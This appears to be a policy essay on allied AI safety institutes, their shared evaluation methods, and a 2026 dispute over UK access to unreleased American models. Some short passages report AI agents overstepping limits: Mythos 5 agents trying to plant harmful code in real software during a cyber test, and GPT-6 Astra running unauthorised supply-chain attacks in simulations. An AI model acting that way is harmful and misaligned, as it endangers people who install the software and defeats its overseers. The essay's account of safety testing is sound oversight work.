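NIST acknowledged that small differences in method and model setup affected the results of the first exercise. The second used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The testers also used AI models to grade the answers, but these graders were less reliable in some languages than in others, so people still had to check the grades. An American laboratory that tests mostly in English could easily miss both problems, which matter a good deal to Kenyan or Malaysian users.

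The third exercise was mainly about how to test agents, and the institutes did not try to rank the models. Their published account lists nine participants, not including the United States, so the other members had begun to develop methods without American help well before the access dispute of 2026.

Britain and the United States have also tested models together. Under an April 2024 agreement, they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results that November and December. UK AISI lists no later joint report of this kind on an American model among its publications. The next joint assessment it lists, from July 2026, covers Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which the two institutes found to be worse at hacking than the leading American models. The United States has an obvious interest in publishing that result with an ally's name on it. But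 UK AISI had its own reasons to test the model. It reported the same month that recent open Chinese models were about four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Common guidance

In February 2026 the members published an agreement that testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report how uncertain the results are, and consider other languages and cultures. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) records what they could not settle, including how much to publish about dangerous abilities and how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it.

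The network's first full guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul. It is for independent testers, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its four parts. These cover choosing a goal and suitable tests, making results comparable, running the tests and keeping records, and *elicitation*, which means finding out the best a model can do by giving it tools, better instructions or more time. A tester who does elicitation badly may report that a dangerous model is harmless.

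The guidance builds more on NIST AI 800-2, an American document about running automated tests, than on any other document. The members added their own advice, particularly on elicitation, and three published separate papers on the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole products, Canada about what to disclose, and France about what to do first when time and money are short. Their use of the American text is therefore not clearly a sign of deference. No member had to accept it to get anything else, and it saved them work, much as foreign regulators once saved work by copying American reactor rules.

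Testing tools have spread the other way, from Britain to the United States. In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes and independent testers now use it, including some in the United States. An ally with good engineers can thus influence how Americans test models, even though it has no power over the companies that build them.

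The institutes have converged only on measurement. The guidance does not specify what result should stop a company from releasing a model. If the Basel Committee had agreed on how to measure a bank's capital but set no 8 percent minimum, banks would have been easier to compare but no safer. Common measurement still has some value, because it will make it easier for governments to write a limit later and harder for developers to blame a bad result on unusual methods.

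### Dropping the word "safety"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vice President Vance criticized AI regulation in Paris. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December the international network of these institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as its coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

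The allies have not all followed the United States in dropping "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain dropped the word so soon after Vance's speech that ministers probably had the new administration in mind, but they did so almost four months before the Americans renamed their own institute. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore kept it. Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, when the word was already out of favour in Washington.

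At least in Britain, the institute's work changed less than its name. The government said UK AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The institute kept testing whether models could help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons. It also did more work on whether models might act against their users' wishes, and by February 2026 a research fund it runs had raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects.

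The instructions for CAISI, the American institute, changed more. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. He also told it to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. When an allied institute works with CAISI on standards, its partner's job therefore includes opposing some of the rules the ally's own government might write.

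The network has also narrowed its focus. In 2024 its members agreed to develop a shared scientific basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI. By February 2026 they could not agree on whether a test needs a *risk model*, an account of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. Suppose an AI system answers 80 percent of difficult questions about viruses correctly. Officials would need a risk model to judge whether that ability helps an amateur start an outbreak or whether the laboratory work is still the hard part. The members had a fair reason not to settle whether every test needs one, since some tests measure only general performance. American influence may have contributed to the narrower focus, but no public document shows that the United States demanded it.

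### The dispute over unreleased models

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is limited to approved organisations. UK AISI tested the first version of Mythos in spring 2026 and described the test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, it also tested Mythos 5, even though only selected American organisations could use that model at first.

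Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, although similar American organisations had received the model. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. OpenAI was still cooperating and had just let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

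On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Two days earlier, the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller GPT-6 models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The companies could again share unreleased models, and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that this included models from Google DeepMind.

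Much of the story comes from people who did not give their names:

| Claim | First report | Confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release | Financial Times, early September | The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it |
| The White House asked the companies to wait | Politico, 24 September, from a US official and another unnamed source | An unnamed British official, to Bloomberg, the next day |
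| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph, 11 October | None from the White House or the companies when the news broke |
| UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's report on the model, November | The company stated it openly |

The White House and OpenAI had not commented to Bloomberg, and Anthropic had declined to comment to Politico (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Reuters also got no immediate reply about the US reversal (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

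The last row is the best evidence that testing has resumed. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on UK AISI's tests among the contents of Anthropic's report on the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, counting from Politico's report to The Telegraph's. The gap lasted at least 40 days for Mythos 5.1, because that model had been in use since 1 September.

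Nobody has published the date of the American request, so it is unclear whether it explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks before the news came out. Another possible explanation is an incident in one of UK AISI's cyber tests, in which agents running on Mythos 5 tried to plant harmful code in real software. A person rejected the code and investigators found no damage, but Anthropic then paused some of outsiders' cyber tests. But Anthropic wrote when it released Mythos 5.1 that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access. This suggests that Washington had a say, whatever else Anthropic was worried about.

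A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. A model that is very good at finding security flaws is useful to attackers, so there is a case for letting defenders use it first and limiting who has access. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Each additional place that runs a model gives thieves another target. UK AISI announced on 1 October that it had tightened the security of its tests, which may have helped change American minds.

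But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and they also need time to fix it. The official also gave a simpler reason, "they're American companies", which would apply however secure the British laboratory was.

Even a rule that merely lets the United States test first could leave an ally no time to test a model before release. If American tests take 25 of the 30 days that the June 2026 framework allows before release, UK AISI has five days left, enough for a few quick checks but not for a thorough search for dangerous behaviour. If the tests take all 30, UK AISI gets the model when everyone else does or, in the case of Mythos, possibly not at all.

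UK AISI did not defer to the American tests. It had asked for the model, and its minister lobbied to get access back. But for some weeks the United States stopped an ally from carrying out a safety check that had become routine, which was suppression even if the motive was security. The American request worked without any change in British law because British access had always depended on the companies' willingness. The 2024 agreement between the two institutes had promised shared access to models, but it made no visible difference.

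Britain continued to speak out on AI safety after it regained access. The day after The Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to say in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The government also planned to make operators of critical infrastructure report security breaches involving AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek common international safety standards.

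### Different verdicts and separate partnerships

The 2024 tests of o1 are evidence that allied institutes judge models for themselves, because the British results differed from the American ones. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, gave o1 40 hacking challenges. It solved 45 percent of them, compared with 35 percent for the best older model. UK AISI used a different set of challenges, and o1 solved 36 percent of those at apprentice level, compared with 46 percent for the best older model. The two institutes published both results in the same report.

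This was more a difference in measurement than a disagreement about safety. There is no publicly known case of an allied institute calling a model too dangerous after CAISI had accepted it, or of the reverse. The absence of such cases is weak evidence for or against deference, because the institutes rarely say whether a company should release a model. They describe what the model can do and leave the decision to the developer.

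UK AISI has been willing to embarrass American companies. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, it announced that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These attacks hide harmful code in software that other people will install. An institute mainly worried about losing access might have waited a few weeks to publish the finding.

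The allies have also signed agreements with one another. On 13 October 2026, two days after the news of the American reversal, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three areas of work:

- **Standards.** The two countries will develop security standards that each can recognise, and look for areas where common international standards would help.
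- **Information.** They will share more about the risks of frontier AI, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports.
- **Testing.** Their experts will meet regularly to discuss new abilities and methods, and the governments will explore exchanging staff and coordinating tests.

UK AISI had already made a similar agreement with Australia's institute in May and issued a joint statement with Germany in June, so this agreement may not be a response to the dispute, despite its timing. Its commitments are also modest. The governments will only "explore" coordinated tests, and neither can promise the other access to a model that a company has not agreed to share. The United States also belongs to Five Eyes, so even the intelligence channel is not fully separate from Washington.

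Other institutes have specialised, partly because they cannot match Britain's budget. Singapore has become the network's expert on languages and finished products, which suits a country that mostly buys and adapts AI. Australia's institute advises regulators on whether existing laws cover new risks. France brought together its cybersecurity authority, a computer science institute, a testing laboratory and a government data team instead of creating a new agency. South Korea has written its institute into the AI Basic Act, which makes it harder for a future government to abolish than an office set up by a minister.

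Japan has stayed closer to the United States. In 2024, Japan's institute and NIST matched Japan's guidelines for business to the American framework for managing AI risks, so that a company following one could see what the other required. This was convergence while both governments wanted careful risk management. If NIST weakened its framework, Japan's decision to follow or not would show whether it had been deferring all along.

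### If American access ended

Every institute could still test publicly available models. UK AISI did not need permission to test GPT-6 Astra once OpenAI had released it. But testing after release comes too late to keep a dangerous model off the market, and safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. A tester who has only Fable can try to get around its safeguards, but if it refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester still doesn't know how well Mythos would have done. Allied testers lost access to Fable as well in June 2026, when the United States took Anthropic's two best models off the market.

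Open models, whose weights anyone can download, would be the next best thing to test. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. A country that tested only open models would therefore learn about a new dangerous capability roughly half a year after the leading closed models had acquired it. It would still get some warning of what ordinary criminals will soon be able to use, since they can download open models too.

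The allies' positions otherwise differ. The EU could use the AI Office's legal powers, and France has Mistral, which could supply its models without asking Washington. South Korea has several developers, including LG and Naver, and Canada has Cohere. None of these companies is at the frontier, so testing their models would maintain the institutes' skills but reveal little about the most dangerous systems. Britain hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters and has a research agreement with the company, but the company's American parent, Alphabet, would be under the same pressure as OpenAI. Australia, Singapore and Kenya would have to rely on public models and on whatever their partners told them.

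Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should prepare by expanding beyond pre-release testing. It could help private testing companies grow, set requirements for the testers of critical systems, and lead research on problems such as verifying what an AI agent has done. They think Britain is well placed for this because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. These plans are sensible and would keep good engineers in government, but ministers still wouldn't learn from them what an unreleased American model can do.

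### A legal right to test

Britain could give UK AISI a legal right to test models instead of relying on voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a planned AI bill would make those agreements binding, but the bill never appeared.

A British law giving inspectors the right to see a model would help in some ways. A company could no longer refuse access just because it was busy or disliked the last report. Washington would also find it harder to ask a company privately for a favour, because complying would break British law. Inspectors would not have to worry that a harsh verdict might lose them access to the next model.

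But Parliament can only set conditions for doing business in Britain. Suppose Britain provides 4 percent of a developer's annual sales. If the developer released its model there a month late to avoid handing it over early, it would lose at most one month of those sales, or about 0.3 percent of its annual total. Many companies would accept that loss to avoid a confrontation with the White House. British users would still benefit from the institute's testing, but the rest of the world would already have the model.

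Allies could make the delay more expensive by acting together. If a group of them accounted for 20 percent of sales and refused the model until one of their institutes had tested it, a month's delay would cost up to 1.7 percent of annual sales. Each government would have to trust a test that another had run, and the network's shared methods would help with that. The group would also share the cost of any American retaliation. No government has proposed such an arrangement, and Britain and Canada have agreed only to work towards standards that both can recognise.

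A compulsory system might also lead companies to cooperate less. Anthropic and OpenAI have let UK AISI work with them for months on finding and fixing weaknesses, but a company under legal orders might provide only what the law demanded. To avoid this, a law could require a basic test and leave deeper cooperation voluntary.

American export controls are the hardest obstacle to enforcing a British right to test models. If Washington banned a developer from sending an unreleased model abroad and Britain required the developer to provide it, the developer would have to break one country's law or leave the British market. It would probably leave, because the United States can take the developer's models off the market everywhere. A legal right to test would therefore protect UK AISI well against a reluctant company, but much less well if the American government were determined to block access.
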